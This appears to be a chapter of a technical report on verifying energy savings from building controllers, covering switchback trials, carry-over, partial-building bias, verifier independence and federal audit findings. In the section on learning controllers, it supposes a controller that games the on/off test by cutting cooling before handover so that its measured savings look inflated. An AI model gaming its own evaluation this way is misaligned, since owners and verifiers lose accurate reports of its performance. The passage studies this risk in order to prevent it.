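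A non-routine event must be unrelated to the measure, so most changes can be classified by asking whether they would have happened in the same building under the old controls. If so, the change altered Y₀, the energy the building would have used without the measure, and calls for an adjustment. If not, the change is an effect of the measure and should not be adjusted for, even when the parties dislike the result.

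When the controller changes a setpoint, the change is part of the measure, so there should be no adjustment. The plan still needs to record the old setpoints, since they define what the building would have done without the controller. If a new tenant with temperature-sensitive equipment insists on 21 °C instead of 24 °C in summer, that is a non-routine event, because the old controls would have had to meet the same demand. To distinguish these cases later, the system must log who or what made each change and why.

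When an operator overrides the controller, whether to adjust the savings depends on the reason. If the operator takes over because the rooms are too warm or the controller behaves oddly, the lost savings are part of the measure's performance, since a controller that people keep switching off saves less energy. If the operator has to run full ventilation for a week to clear smoke from a neighbouring fire, that week is a non-routine event, because the old controls would have needed the same override. Careless overrides by the owner's staff are the most contentious. They reduce the energy saved, so the savings report should include their effect without adjustment, but a contract can separately compensate the vendor if it assigns that risk to the owner.

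When the vendor updates the control software, the measure changes, but the energy the building would have used under the old controls stays the same. The update therefore gives no reason to adjust the baseline, whether savings rise or fall. A faulty update is not a non-routine event, even if the vendor describes it as an equipment failure, which New South Wales lists as a possible event, because the old controls would not have had that fault. Similarly, a chiller breakdown caused by age is a non-routine event, but early wear caused by the new controller switching the chiller on and off too often is an effect of the measure. Reports should give the version and date of each update and show savings separately for each version. If the customer buys the upgrade as a separate project with its own savings claim, the parties have to divide the savings so that they count each kilowatt-hour only once.

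Occupants may change their habits because an efficiency measure has changed their comfort. Suppose a controller saves 100 kWh a day by letting offices cool to 19 °C, and twenty people respond by running 1 kW heaters under their desks for three hours a day. The meter then shows a net saving of 40 kWh a day. The vendor could point out that plug loads are a static factor and ask for an adjustment of 60 kWh, but should not get one, because people would not have brought in the heaters without the controller.

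In a real building, the cause is rarely so clear. Some of the heaters may belong to a new team that would have brought them anyway. Complaint records, room temperatures and the dates when the heaters appeared can help divide the 60 kWh, though probably not precisely. If the evidence doesn't settle the split, IPMVP's principle of conservative M&V supports making no adjustment for the heaters and reporting 40 kWh.

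## Measuring savings by switching the controller on and off

Disputes over adjustments are usually about how much energy the building would have used without the upgrade. An engineer can only estimate this for new insulation, but with control software can often restore the old controls for a day and read the meter. Readings from those days then largely replace the estimates of a baseline model.

### IPMVP's on/off test

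EVO's public-comment draft includes an on/off test, in which the team records energy use with an energy-saving measure running, then switches the measure off and immediately records energy use again. If the conditions that affect energy use are the same in both periods, the savings are the difference between the two readings. The draft gives a change in control logic as an example of a suitable measure, because an engineer can often remove and restore it without harming the building's operation.

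The draft attaches three conditions:

- Each period must be long enough for the building to run stably.
- The periods must cover the normal range of operation, which may mean repeating the test in different seasons or at different production rates. A controller that saves 12% in April may save 3% in August.
- The measurement boundary must be narrow enough for the switch to make a clear difference at the meter. A controller that runs one floor of a tower may not show up on the tower's main meter.

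The draft also warns that someone may switch such a measure off, by accident or on purpose, when it should be on. For example, an operator who restores the old controls for a test can easily forget to switch back until the next bill arrives. The draft asks for efforts to keep the measure running. One inexpensive safeguard would be an automatic return to the new controls, with an alarm if the return fails.

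The draft describes the test without giving a rule for choosing the dates. A vendor who chooses them can bias the result, as a controller does when it hands back control on busy days.

### Drawing the days at random

*Novel M&V* (2024), from the Center for the Built Environment at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a way to remove that choice. At fixed intervals, such as every day, software randomly chooses between the old and new controls. Statisticians call this a switchback test. The centre also recommends blocking, which means randomizing within small groups of similar days so that one controller can't get all the Mondays by chance.

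A hypothetical two-week trial tests a new controller in an office with cooling. For each weekday, a coin toss decides whether the controller is on in the first week or the second.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Off, 820 kWh | On, 700 kWh | On, 765 kWh | Off, 840 kWh | On, 695 kWh |
| Week 2 | On, 760 kWh | Off, 790 kWh | Off, 805 kWh | On, 730 kWh | Off, 745 kWh |
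| Off minus on | 60 kWh | 90 kWh | 40 kWh | 110 kWh | 50 kWh |

The differences average 70 kWh a day, or 8.75% of the 800 kWh the office uses on an average day under the old controls. Their standard deviation is 29 kWh, so the standard error of the average is 29 / √5 = 13 kWh. With only five pairs, a 95% margin is 2.78 standard errors, which gives savings of 70 ± 36 kWh a day.

Some modelling can still help to correct for weather differences between "on" and "off" days. If the "on" days were 0.5 °C warmer on average and each degree adds 10 kWh of cooling, the correction raises the estimated savings to 75 kWh. A 20% error in the modelled effect of temperature would change that result by only 1 kWh. In a comparison with an earlier summer that was 3 °C cooler, the same error would change the result by 6 kWh.

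The coin tosses also provide a test that needs no assumptions about the errors. If the controller had no effect on any day, a different toss would only have reversed the sign of that weekday's difference. Five tosses have 32 equally likely outcomes, and only one gives an average as high as 70 kWh. The probability of getting such a result by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Taking readings every minute wouldn't strengthen this evidence, because there were still only five tosses. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 trip requests in 20 blocks and so has only 20 independent assignments.

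A switchback test is also less sensitive to non-routine events than a before-and-after comparison. If a tenant's servers add 40 kWh a day from the start of the second week, the extra load falls on three "off" days and two "on" days, so the estimated savings are 8 kWh a day too high. If the office had run the old controls for the whole first week and the new ones for the whole second week, the estimate would have been 40 kWh a day too low.

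### When to stop

Two weeks in one season is too short for a contract, so the test has to continue until the evidence is good enough. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) warns that repeating the analysis as data arrive is incorrect unless the analyst corrects for it. An analyst who checks the savings ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, will find a false saving or loss about 19% of the time when the controller has no effect.

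The Center for the Built Environment uses a sequential test, which sets stricter limits at each check to account for checking the data repeatedly. The analyst fixes the stopping criteria in advance and reports the savings only when the data meet all of them. Good criteria would include the width of the uncertainty interval and the range of weather covered. Stopping when the savings reach some target is riskier, because the trial will tend to end after a run of days when savings happened to be high.

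### Heat stored in the building

Walls, floors and furniture store heat, so one day's control affects the next day's energy use, an effect called carry-over. Suppose the new controller leaves the office 1 °C warmer in the evening than the old controls would. On the first day after a switch back, the old controls use an extra 30 kWh to remove that heat. After a switch the other way, the new controller starts with a cooler building and uses 30 kWh less on its first day. The true savings are still 70 kWh a day.

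| Schedule | Average "off" day (kWh) | Average "on" day (kWh) | Estimated savings (kWh/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching (the true values) | 800 | 730 | 70 |
| Strict daily alternation | 830 | 700 | 130 |
| Random daily draw | 815 | 715 | 100 |
| Random daily draw, without the first day after each switch | 800 | 730 | 70 |

Under strict alternation, every day follows a switch, so the estimate is nearly twice the true figure and the analyst has no unaffected days to use instead. With a random draw, half the days follow a switch, and the analyst can drop them. *Conservative Inference in Switchback Experiments* (Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues, 2026) confirms mathematically that carry-over can bias a simple difference between averages.

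If the controller is randomly set to on or off each day, dropping the days that follow a switch removes about half the data and makes the savings estimate less precise. Drawing the setting for three days at a time reduces the loss to about one day in six, but the trial then has a third as many independent assignments.

The right switching interval depends on how long the building holds heat. Engineers describe this with a time constant, the time a temperature difference takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. One floor of a simulated house in Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, has a time constant of 6.4 hours. A temperature difference left alone there would shrink to 73% of its original size after two hours and 2% after a day. In a heavy concrete building with a time constant of 50 hours, 62% would remain after a day.

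Liu and Zhong describe a check for carry-over that uses the trial's own data. The analyst first tests whether assignments from before the current period affect energy use, then whether assignments from more than one period back do, and so on until a test finds no effect. This gives a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts. A short trial may miss a real effect, so an engineer's knowledge of the building still matters.

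### The trial on 639 buildings

Berkeley researchers tested the randomised method in *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*, using two years of hourly energy data from 639 commercial buildings in various climates. They applied it to a common control change that adjusts the chilled water temperature according to the weather outside.

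The conventional method used one year of data before the measure and one year after it. The randomised method switched the measure on and off throughout.

| | Conventional method | Randomised method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical duration | 104 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Accuracy | Reference | Median improvement of 74% |
| Uncertainty | Reference | Smaller |
| With non-routine events, such as a change in occupancy | Can be far from the true savings | Much closer to the true savings |

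If the 74% refers to the size of the error, the randomised method would typically be wrong by about 1 percentage point where a conventional estimate was wrong by 4.

However, the researchers simulated the chilled-water measure instead of applying it in the buildings, which is how they knew the true savings. The noise, odd weeks and slow changes in the data came from real buildings, so the trial is strong evidence that random switching works despite them. It is weaker evidence about controllers, because a simulated temperature reset follows a fixed rule. Uncomfortable tenants can't override it, and how much it heats or cools the walls depends on the researchers' assumptions.

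The 36 weeks are also less than a full year. The researchers examined how the start date and adjusting to different weather affected the result. In a real project, a trial from January to early September would have to infer the savings for October to December from similar weather in spring.

The method was also tested live in a Chicago building, with a control strategy from a software company. The Center for the Built Environment reports that the method produced a result faster and more accurately than existing methods. Accuracy is harder to establish than speed in a single building, because no one knows that building's true savings.

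### When the controller learns during the trial

A switchback test is meant to compare two fixed ways of running a building, but a learning controller changes over time, and the test can affect what it learns.

Switching the controller off for half the days of a trial halves the data it collects from its own decisions. If its savings grow with experience, the trial will understate what it eventually achieves. The controller may also train on data from the "off" days. The learner in *From Data to Valves* trains each night on the commands the building carried out, whether they came from the learner or the old controls, so a trial would give it new examples of the old controls every other day. Those examples could make its behavior more stable or slow its improvement.

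Dropping a few hours of data after each switch doesn't remove the effect of learning, because what the controller learned on Monday stays in its model for the rest of the trial. The measured savings therefore apply to the controller as trained under that switching schedule. To prevent learning during the trial, a team can train the controller and freeze it beforehand, but the result then applies only to the frozen version.

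Operators can also learn from the new controller. If they notice that it runs the chilled water 2 °C warmer without complaints, they may start doing the same on "off" days. The measured savings then shrink, even though the improvement on those days came from using the controller.

A controller that plans ahead, knows when it will be switched off and counts only its own energy use can lower its total by cutting back just before the handover. In the invented office, it could stop cooling early on its last afternoon and save 20 kWh, but the old controls would then use 20 kWh more the next morning. Each such switch shifts the comparison by 40 kWh, so savings of 70 kWh would be measured as 110 kWh. A controller that doesn't know about the handover may cause the opposite error by cooling the building overnight to prepare for a hot day, which reduces the energy the old controls use that day.

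Liu and Zhong call the influence of future assignments anticipation, and they test for it by checking whether the controller's energy use in the evening is related to the next day's draw. If no information about the draw reached the controller, the two should be unrelated. Keeping the schedule secret until the moment of the switch prevents most anticipation, but a controller trained during the trial could still learn that the next morning's energy use isn't counted against it about half the time. Requiring it to hand back the building at an agreed temperature prevents it from exploiting this. Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated controller had a similar rule for the end of the season.

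Changing to a new version of the controller in the middle of a trial does less harm than it would with an ordinary baseline. Each version has its own "off" days from the same weeks, so the analyst can estimate its savings separately, though less precisely. If three versions each run for a third of the trial, the margin of error for each is about √3, or 1.7, times as wide as for the whole trial. Averaging the savings over all three gives a figure for a mix of versions that no customer will run again.

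Finally, a controller may drop out on a day that the draw assigned to "on". The hotel system in *From Data to Valves*, for example, is designed to hand back control when its measured rate of violations reaches 60%. An analyst who relabels those days as "off" removes the controller's worst days from its results and adds them to the old controls' results. Analysts can avoid this error by keeping each day in the group to which the draw assigned it, as medical researchers do with patients who stop taking a drug during a trial.

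### Whether "off" still means the old building

The test measures savings against whatever runs on the "off" days. In the first month, that is usually the old control logic with its old settings, but five years later it may be something else.

Savings look too large if nobody keeps the old controller's settings up to date. For example, if the building's opening hours change but the old schedule doesn't, because the old controller runs only one day in ten, the plant cools empty offices until 9 p.m. on "off" days. The new controller is then credited with savings that a caretaker could have achieved with a timer. Different comfort settings have a similar effect. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* gives the example of two controllers that are identical except that one turns the system off at night. That one saves a lot of energy, but because of the setting rather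 than better control. The paper recommends using the same desired temperatures, permitted deviations and airflow limits for both controllers.

Improvements to the old controls make savings look smaller, as does any hardware that stays in place. If the project also installed variable-speed pumps, the pumps save energy on "off" days too, so the test measures only the effect of the software.

A team can help keep the "off" mode from drifting away from the original controls by archiving the old logic, setpoints and schedules and logging every later change to them. It can also compare energy use on the first "off" days with the predictions of a baseline model fitted to data from before the installation. Close agreement is good evidence that "off" restores the building's original operation. If a gap appears in later years, either the building or the "off" mode has changed, and the log should help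 the team tell which.

It is harder to determine how the old controls would have changed over time, since few owners leave a control system untouched for ten years. Running the original logic in today's building measures savings against the controls as they were, which may not be the comparison a ten-year contract requires. A sensible compromise is to list the updates a competent operator would have made anyway, such as new opening hours, and apply them to both modes.

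### Who pays for the "off" days

The office loses some savings every day the controller is off. If the controller saved 70 kWh every day of the week, a 36-week trial with it off on half the days would lose 126 × 70 = 8,820 kWh. That is about a third of the first year's savings, but only 3.5% of the savings over a ten-year contract. EVO's draft says that M&V should normally cost little compared with the value of the savings, which is much easier to achieve with a long contract than a short one.

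The controller can be switched off less often, but the savings estimate will be less precise. For a fixed number of days, the standard error is smallest when the controller is off for half of them. It is 1.25 times as large with a fifth of the days off, and 1.67 times as large with a tenth. A practical pattern is an even split until the stopping criteria are met, then one day off in ten to check that the savings last. In the office, those later checks would increase energy use by about 2,600 kWh a year.

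Under a contract that shares savings, the vendor and owner by default share the loss of savings on "off" days. If the vendor earns 40% of the savings, it bears 40% of that loss and the owner bears the rest. The vendor may ask to be paid as if the controller had been on. That is defensible when the owner wanted the test, but it leaves the owner with the whole loss, so the contract should specify who bears it before the test begins.

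### Live trials of learned controllers

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known live trial, in which DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane let a learned controller run the chiller plants at two sites. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the savings were 9% at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

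The on/off test alternated control daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

Two hours would be far too short for testing a controller that changes room temperatures. It is more plausible here because the controller ran the plant that supplies the cold water and had to keep the occupants as comfortable as before. Grouping hours by cooling load is reasonable for the same reason. If the controller had changed how much cooling the rooms received, grouping by load would have hidden the effect.

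The controller also kept changing during the trial, so the published savings are averages over its different versions. The researchers retrained it each day and several times changed the software that carried out its commands. For training, they preferred data from days when it was running, because the old controls rarely varied their settings and their data contained little information about how other settings would perform. Savings rose during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons, but the trial's design can't separate their effects.

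Engineers had also changed the "off" mode by tuning the rule-based controls when they prepared the sites, so Luo and colleagues expect savings against an average plant to be higher than 9% to 13%. That may be true, but some of those savings would come from the tuning, which an owner could buy without the learned controller. Savings over a full year could also be lower, because the controller saved most in cool weather and at low loads, and the trials took place mainly between the warm and cool seasons. A hot summer would probably reduce the percentage.

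Later trials are few and mostly smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Luo and colleagues' work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports a trial by Silvestri and colleagues, who ran a learned controller in a real building heated and cooled through its structure. Over a two-month cooling season, it kept indoor temperatures 68% closer to target than the best rule-based controller, with no increase in energy use. A savings report would not have shown this improvement in comfort.

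The residential trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* shows why timing matters. The researchers interleaved days of ordinary control with days of model predictive control in the winter of 2022–23. They ran the reinforcement-learning controller in January and February 2025 and compared it with the ordinary-control days from two years earlier, so its savings estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the house in between. Each of the two advanced controllers had only 23 usable days of data.

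*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) examined 104 papers on field trials and judged that 71% had used methods that may give unreliable savings. In the remaining papers, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, weighted by trial length. Only 16 of the 104 papers tested reinforcement learning. The reviewers recommend testing for at least a week, and preferably a month or more, against measured use in the same building. Real trials are also scarce in data centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of energy control, of which 18 used only simulation and five reached physical equipment or a working facility.

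### Controllers that run only part of a building

Even perfect randomisation would not correct for heat from neighbouring rooms when a trial controls only part of a building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, which Khabbazi and Kircher published in February 2026, re-examined the 80 papers on commercial buildings from the earlier review. In 46 of them, the researchers had controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat when reporting savings.

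For example, a heated room might lose 45 watts to the outdoors for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, and exchange 90 watts with the rest of the building for every degree of temperature difference between them. A new controller lowers the room's temperature by 1 °C.

| Heat supplied by | Change |
|---|---|
| The room's own heating | −135 W |
| The neighbours' heating | +90 W |
| The whole building | −45 W |

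The room's meter shows three times the real savings, because two-thirds of the heat that the room's own heating no longer supplies now comes from its neighbours through the inside walls. Switching the controller on and off at random would give the same overestimate, since the neighbours' heating is outside the measurement boundary on every day of the trial.

In the paper's example, the controller ran a quarter of the floor area of a simulated building in Indiana during five very cold days. Heating that quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. But heating the rest cost $31.70 instead of $30.49, so the building as a whole saved $0.62, or 1.5% of its bill.

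If energy prices change slowly, the overstatement relative to the true savings is a simple ratio:

overstatement = (heat exchange with neighbours) / (heat exchange with the outdoors)

Here the ratio is 90 / 45, or 200%, close to the 195% in the simulation. For a room with no outside wall, the denominator is zero and all of the apparent savings are false.

The surest remedy is to meter the whole building, but a saving of 1.5% is very hard to detect at the main meter. Khabbazi and Kircher therefore derive a correction. The amount to subtract from the room's apparent savings is

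α₁₂ × ∫ a(t) × [T(t) − T̃(t)] dt

where α₁₂ is the heat exchange with the neighbours per degree, a(t) is the price of their heat, T(t) is the temperature that the room would have had under the old controls, and T̃(t) is its temperature under the new controller. A second version calculates the true savings directly from temperatures, prices and the room's thermal properties. Neither needs a baseline model of energy use. They do need T(t), which is itself a counterfactual. It is easy to supply if the old controls held a steady 21 °C, and "off" days can supply it otherwise.

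The two researchers tested the ratio over a longer period in their November paper by simulating a two-storey house for a 90-day winter, with the controller running only the ground floor.

| Heating and electricity price | Apparent savings | True savings | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, price varies by time of day | $103 | $62 | 65% |
| Heat pump, flat price | $83 | $29 | 186% |
| Electric resistance, price varies by time of day | $281 | $163 | 72% |
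| Electric resistance, flat price | $230 | $79 | 190% |

The ratio predicts 190.5% in every case. This is nearly exact with flat prices, where the controller saves money by keeping the ground floor cooler. When prices vary by time of day, the prediction is far too high, because about two-thirds of the true savings come from storing heat when prices are low, which takes less heat from the neighbours. Khabbazi and Kircher suggest using the ratio as a screening limit before a trial. A small value supports the design, while a large one is a reason to control more of the building.

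The correction recovered the true savings in all four cases, but this was nearly guaranteed because the simulated house followed the same equations as the correction. A real building has many inside walls with uncertain properties, and air moves between its floors. The researchers still want a field test, perhaps in a house with one floor under advanced control. They consider their two-storey house a mild case, since a room in a large office usually has more adjoining rooms and less outside wall.

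## Who may verify savings, and how independent they must be

Even in a well-designed on/off test, someone has to read the meters, do the calculations and decide whether the result is valid. In many projects the vendor does all of this and gives the customer a figure, which the customer may want someone else to check before paying. The protocols leave most of that choice to the parties.

### Four qualities of a verifier

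Contracts often call for an "independent" verifier without specifying what the verifier should be independent of. It helps to separate four qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | Someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understands buildings, metering and the kind of model in use | An accountant who can check the sums but not the cooling plant |
| Impartiality | Treats evidence the same way whichever side it favours | An engineer who investigates low savings and accepts high ones |
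| Organisational independence | Neither the verifier nor their employer gains from a particular result | A consultant paid a share of the savings |
| Technical independence | Can get the data and rerun the agreed model without relying on the party being judged | A reviewer who sees only the vendor's dashboard |

A person can have some of these without the others. A vendor's engineer may be competent and fair without being independent. An owner's energy manager controls the meter data but may have persuaded the board to buy the system and so want it to succeed. The consultant who proposed the Rumford paper mill's scheme worked for neither the mill nor the grid operator, but the consultant's firm earned 5% of the revenue. A flat fee removes that stake, but a consultant who gets most of their work from one vendor still has a reason to keep that vendor happy.

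Technical independence is the easiest of the four kinds to overlook. Suppose a vendor earns 40% of the savings in an office tower, valued at $0.15 per kWh. Given this year's weather, the learned baseline in the signed M&V plan predicts 1,020,000 kWh. The vendor has since retrained the model, which now predicts 1,050,000 kWh. The meter recorded 945,000 kWh.

The owner hires an outside engineer for a flat fee. She knows both buildings and machine learning, has no ties to the vendor and has no preference about the result. She checks the metered use against the utility's bills, and they agree. She logs in to the vendor's system, enters temperatures from a weather station and runs the baseline herself. The baseline predicts 1,050,000 kWh, so she confirms savings of 105,000 kWh.

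The model in the plan would have given 75,000 kWh. The confirmed figure is 40% higher, and the vendor's fee is $6,300 instead of $4,500. The engineer was competent, impartial and had no stake in the result, but she ran the vendor's current model on the vendor's server, so she could only reproduce the vendor's calculation. With a frozen copy of the agreed model on her own computer, she would have found the 30,000 kWh difference immediately. The new model might be better, but the owner would have known that it wasn't the agreed one.

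She could also have fitted her own baseline to the utility's readings, which requires nothing from the vendor. That can catch gross errors, but the two versions of the vendor's model differ by 3%, and in the Berkeley Lab tests a simple regression was off by more than that over a year in at least half of the buildings. Detecting so small a change reliably requires the frozen copy.

### What IPMVP and Guideline 14 require

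The adherence section of the 2022 edition of IPMVP requires two reviews. The first checks the M&V plan for adherence to the protocol, and the second, done later, checks the savings reports for adherence to both the plan and the protocol. Each review "may be performed by a qualified third party". The clause refers to section 5.1 of the protocol for the details.

The reviews are therefore compulsory, but the reviewer doesn't have to come from outside the project. A draft from the revision that led to this edition more explicitly allowed either an independent party or the project's own developer to verify savings, provided that "quality assurance oversight is performed by a qualified person". A customer can't infer from "verified under IPMVP" that anyone outside the vendor looked at the figures.

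In the same draft, EVO suggests that an owner may need an independent verifier when a contractor both produces the savings and reports them. The verifier should start while the parties are still writing the M&V plan, to make sure that the reports will be as certain as the owner expects. Later, the verifier can help settle disputes. A full review of non-routine adjustments requires a good understanding of the site, so the owner should supply summaries of what has changed there to let the verifier concentrate on the engineering calculations.

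That last suggestion saves time, but it leaves the verifier dependent on the owner's account of events. An owner who wants to pay less could report only the changes that lower savings, so the verifier has to be technically independent of both parties.

ASHRAE's guideline mostly covers how to calculate savings. The outline of the current edition (ASHRAE, 2023) lists no section or annex on who may verify savings or whom they may work for. According to Nimonik's standards listing, the 2023 edition adds material on uncertainty, cost estimation, a modelling toolkit and long-term data storage. Better data storage would help an outside reviewer check the savings years later, regardless of who appoints them.

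Both documents thus allow one vendor to build the controller, fit the baseline, calculate the savings and review the report. Any stricter requirement has to come from a contract, a programme or a law.

### Federal contracts in the United States

The US government buys much of its efficiency work through energy savings performance contracts. A private contractor pays for the improvements, and a federal agency repays the contractor from the savings over as long as 25 years. The contractor guarantees a level of savings for each year, so someone has to check every year whether it met the guarantee.

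The contractor itself may verify the savings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual energy audits* (2014), either the agency or the contractor carries out the yearly audit, depending on the contract. The *M&V Guidelines* (2024, version 5.0) from the US Department of Energy's Federal Energy Management Program describe the usual division of work. Contracts awarded under the department's umbrella agreement must follow the programme's latest guidelines.

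1. The contractor takes the measurements, calculates the savings and writes an annual report.
2. Agency staff witness the inspections and measurements, to the extent set out in the M&V plan.
3. The agency reviews the report and decides whether to approve it.
4. The contractor bases its invoice on the approved savings, and a shortfall can reduce its payments.

The reviewer here is the customer, an agency that overpays if the savings are overstated, so its stake in the result is usually the opposite of the contractor's. Agencies that lack time or expertise can hire a third party, according to a guide to witnessing from the Federal Energy Management Program (2014), which also recommended minimum qualifications for the work. An updated guide replaced it in 2026 and covers how agencies should plan, carry out and document witnessing in each phase of a project, according to the Federal Energy Management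 Program (2026).

Witnessing works best for physical measurements. An official can watch a technician clamp a meter onto a pump's power cable and write down the reading. Watching someone run a learned baseline is much less informative, because the prediction depends on data and training choices from months before.

The guarantee also applies to a project as a whole. The Federal Energy Management Program requires the annual report to show only that the project met its guaranteed total, not that each measure achieved its predicted savings. A learning controller could save nothing for years without anyone noticing if the new lighting in the same contract saved more than predicted.

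Some state programmes rely more on outsiders. The U.S. Department of Energy (2019), drawing on discussions with state programme directors and contractors' M&V experts, describes an approach that requires third-party technical expertise, which either the state programme provides or the building's owner procures.

### Ontario and New South Wales

Ontario's grid operator, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), uses outside evaluators for some purposes and contractors' own reports for others. IESO's *Evaluation Measurement and Verification Protocol V5* provides for an "independent, third-party evaluator" to evaluate whole efficiency programmes. An evaluation administrator sets the scope of the work and manages the evaluator's contract, so the firms that deliver the programme don't choose who evaluates it.

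For individual projects, however, a programme that pays building owners to tune their existing equipment may require the commissioning provider who does the tuning to ensure that the M&V is carried out. IESO's *Existing Building Commissioning Program Measurement & Verification Guide* states that the operator will rely on the resulting reports to pay incentives. The M&V requirements depend on the size of the incentive.

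Combining self-reported savings with an independent evaluation of the whole programme makes sense. A self-reported error in one small project costs little, and the evaluator can detect errors that many projects share. But this protects the programme's budget more than it protects individual customers. An evaluation that finds the programme accurate on average doesn't help an owner whose savings are overstated by 30%.

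In New South Wales, the M&V professional signs a report on the baseline before the project goes ahead, so the professional can't favour whichever baseline would yield the most certificates, even unconsciously. Because the report is signed that early, it can't cover anything that happens to the model later.

### What a certificate proves

The best-known qualification in the field is Certified Measurement and Verification Professional (CMVP). In its draft on M&V issues, EVO describes it as a joint programme with the Association of Energy Engineers and notes that many independent verifiers hold it. By 2022, EVO was listing IPMVP certification among its own activities, alongside training and the protocols (EVO, 2022).

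A certificate is evidence of a person's competence. Its holder may work for the owner, the vendor or neither, and it doesn't give them access to anyone's data. A vendor that advertises a certified professional on its staff has shown that it employs someone qualified, but the customer still needs to ask who pays that person and what they were able to check.

The certificate may also be a weak sign of competence with learned baselines. IPMVP has no recommendations on out-of-sample tests, so a course built around the protocol is unlikely to teach a standard way of doing them, though individual holders may have learned how elsewhere. For a boosted-tree baseline, the owner may need two people, one who knows why a chiller uses more power on humid days and one who can recognise data leaking from the test period into the training set.

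### How accurate self-reported savings are

The Federal Energy Management Program's *Federal Energy Savings Performance Contract Project Performance Reports*, an archived summary of its annual performance reports, puts average reported savings at 105% of the guaranteed amount. Most of the surplus arises because contractors guaranteed only 97% of the savings they had estimated. They reported 102% of the estimate, and 102 / 97 is about 105%.

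All these figures come from the contractors. *Reported Energy and Cost Savings from the DOE ESPC Program*, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for fiscal year 2014, took its data from 156 contractor reports, whose quality varied so much that the laboratory couldn't extract every figure for every project. Studies of this kind show how often contractors report success, but not how many of those reports are correct.

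The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the reported savings. GAO's *Energy Savings* (2005) could not confirm from the agencies' data that savings were covering the contracts' costs. GAO's *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2015) examined 20 contracts, worth about $824 million, of the 530 that seven agencies had awarded between fiscal years 1995 and 2014. GAO chose the 20 to cover a range of dates, sizes and agencies, not at random, so the results can't be generalized to the other 510.

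Reported savings met or exceeded the guarantee in 19 of the 20 projects, but the reports for 14 of the 20 included savings that had not occurred.

GAO traced the missing savings to the agencies. In 13 projects, an agency had not operated or maintained the equipment as agreed, and in six it had removed or abandoned some of it. Five projects had both problems. The contractors had calculated savings as their contracts prescribed, using agreed assumptions about how the agency would use the equipment. If an agency ran the cooling all night, the contractor generally didn't have to estimate the lost savings or deduct them.

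The lost savings varied widely. The Air Force had removed equipment from a sewer upgrade, eliminating savings of over $104,000 a year, about 40% of the project's total, but the contractor still reported them. The most common problem, found in eight projects, was a change to the operating hours or temperature settings of heating and cooling equipment. Where the agencies had estimates, the effect of those changes was generally negligible.

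GAO also didn't calculate a net error for any project, because some measures had done better than expected and may have made up for those that did worse. The programme also benefited from energy prices for a time. When Oak Ridge recalculated the savings of 22 projects in 2007 using actual prices instead of projected ones, 16 had saved more money than reported and six had saved less. Only one project in GAO's sample missed its guarantee, and its contractor reported the shortfall of about $76,000, or 18%.

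The review is therefore better evidence about contracts than about honesty. It points to a risk with learning controllers, which manage operating hours and temperature settings. If the M&V plan assumes that the controller runs the building for 4,000 hours a year, the vendor can correctly report full savings under the plan even if the caretaker switched the system off in March.

### When the customer doesn't check

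A second audit is more worrying because it concerns the review that is supposed to catch such errors. *PBS's $1.7 Billion Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2020), by the Office of Inspector General of the General Services Administration (GSA), examined seven of 15 contracts at the agency, which manages many federal buildings. The seven made up over $1.7 billion of the total.

In Los Angeles, the contractor reported that the project had met its guarantee three years in a row, but GSA's own energy database showed shortfalls of over $539,000 for the same three years. GSA paid in full anyway, and its officials could not explain why nobody had looked into the difference. Some of the gap might have had a legitimate explanation, such as an adjustment for weather. The inspector general wanted payments withheld until GSA had worked out the correct amounts.

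For a project at two sites in Maryland, the contractor guaranteed utility savings of $2,701,713 in the first year, but the bills showed savings of $2,595,127. GSA paid the guaranteed amount without comparing the two figures, which would have taken only a subtraction, and overpaid by $106,586.

GSA had also failed to witness measurements as required in six of the seven projects. In St. Louis, its staff witnessed the post-installation checks for only one of 12 measures. For the Caribbean projects, the team relied on the measurements in the contractor's own report. In Los Angeles, GSA counted on saving over $69,000 a year from hand dryers the contractor had installed in the bathrooms, but paper towels were still available and nobody checked whether people were using fewer of them.

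Officials told the auditors that the contracts were especially complex and difficult to administer. The central office had two dedicated staff for 23 contracts worth over $2.3 billion. GSA's buildings commissioner agreed with the recommendations, which included better reviews and training.

Seven large contracts at one agency are a small sample, and weak evidence about a private landlord with a single building. Neither audit compared projects that had outside verification with similar ones that didn't, so neither can show how much an outsider would have helped. In St. Louis, a facilitator from the Department of Energy, which was not a party to the contract, helped review the first annual report. The review found that the contractor had skipped M&V on some measures and left earlier deficiencies uncorrected. GSA still paid in full, which suggests that a verifier's findings protect the customer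 only if someone has to act on them before payment.

### Should outside verification be compulsory?

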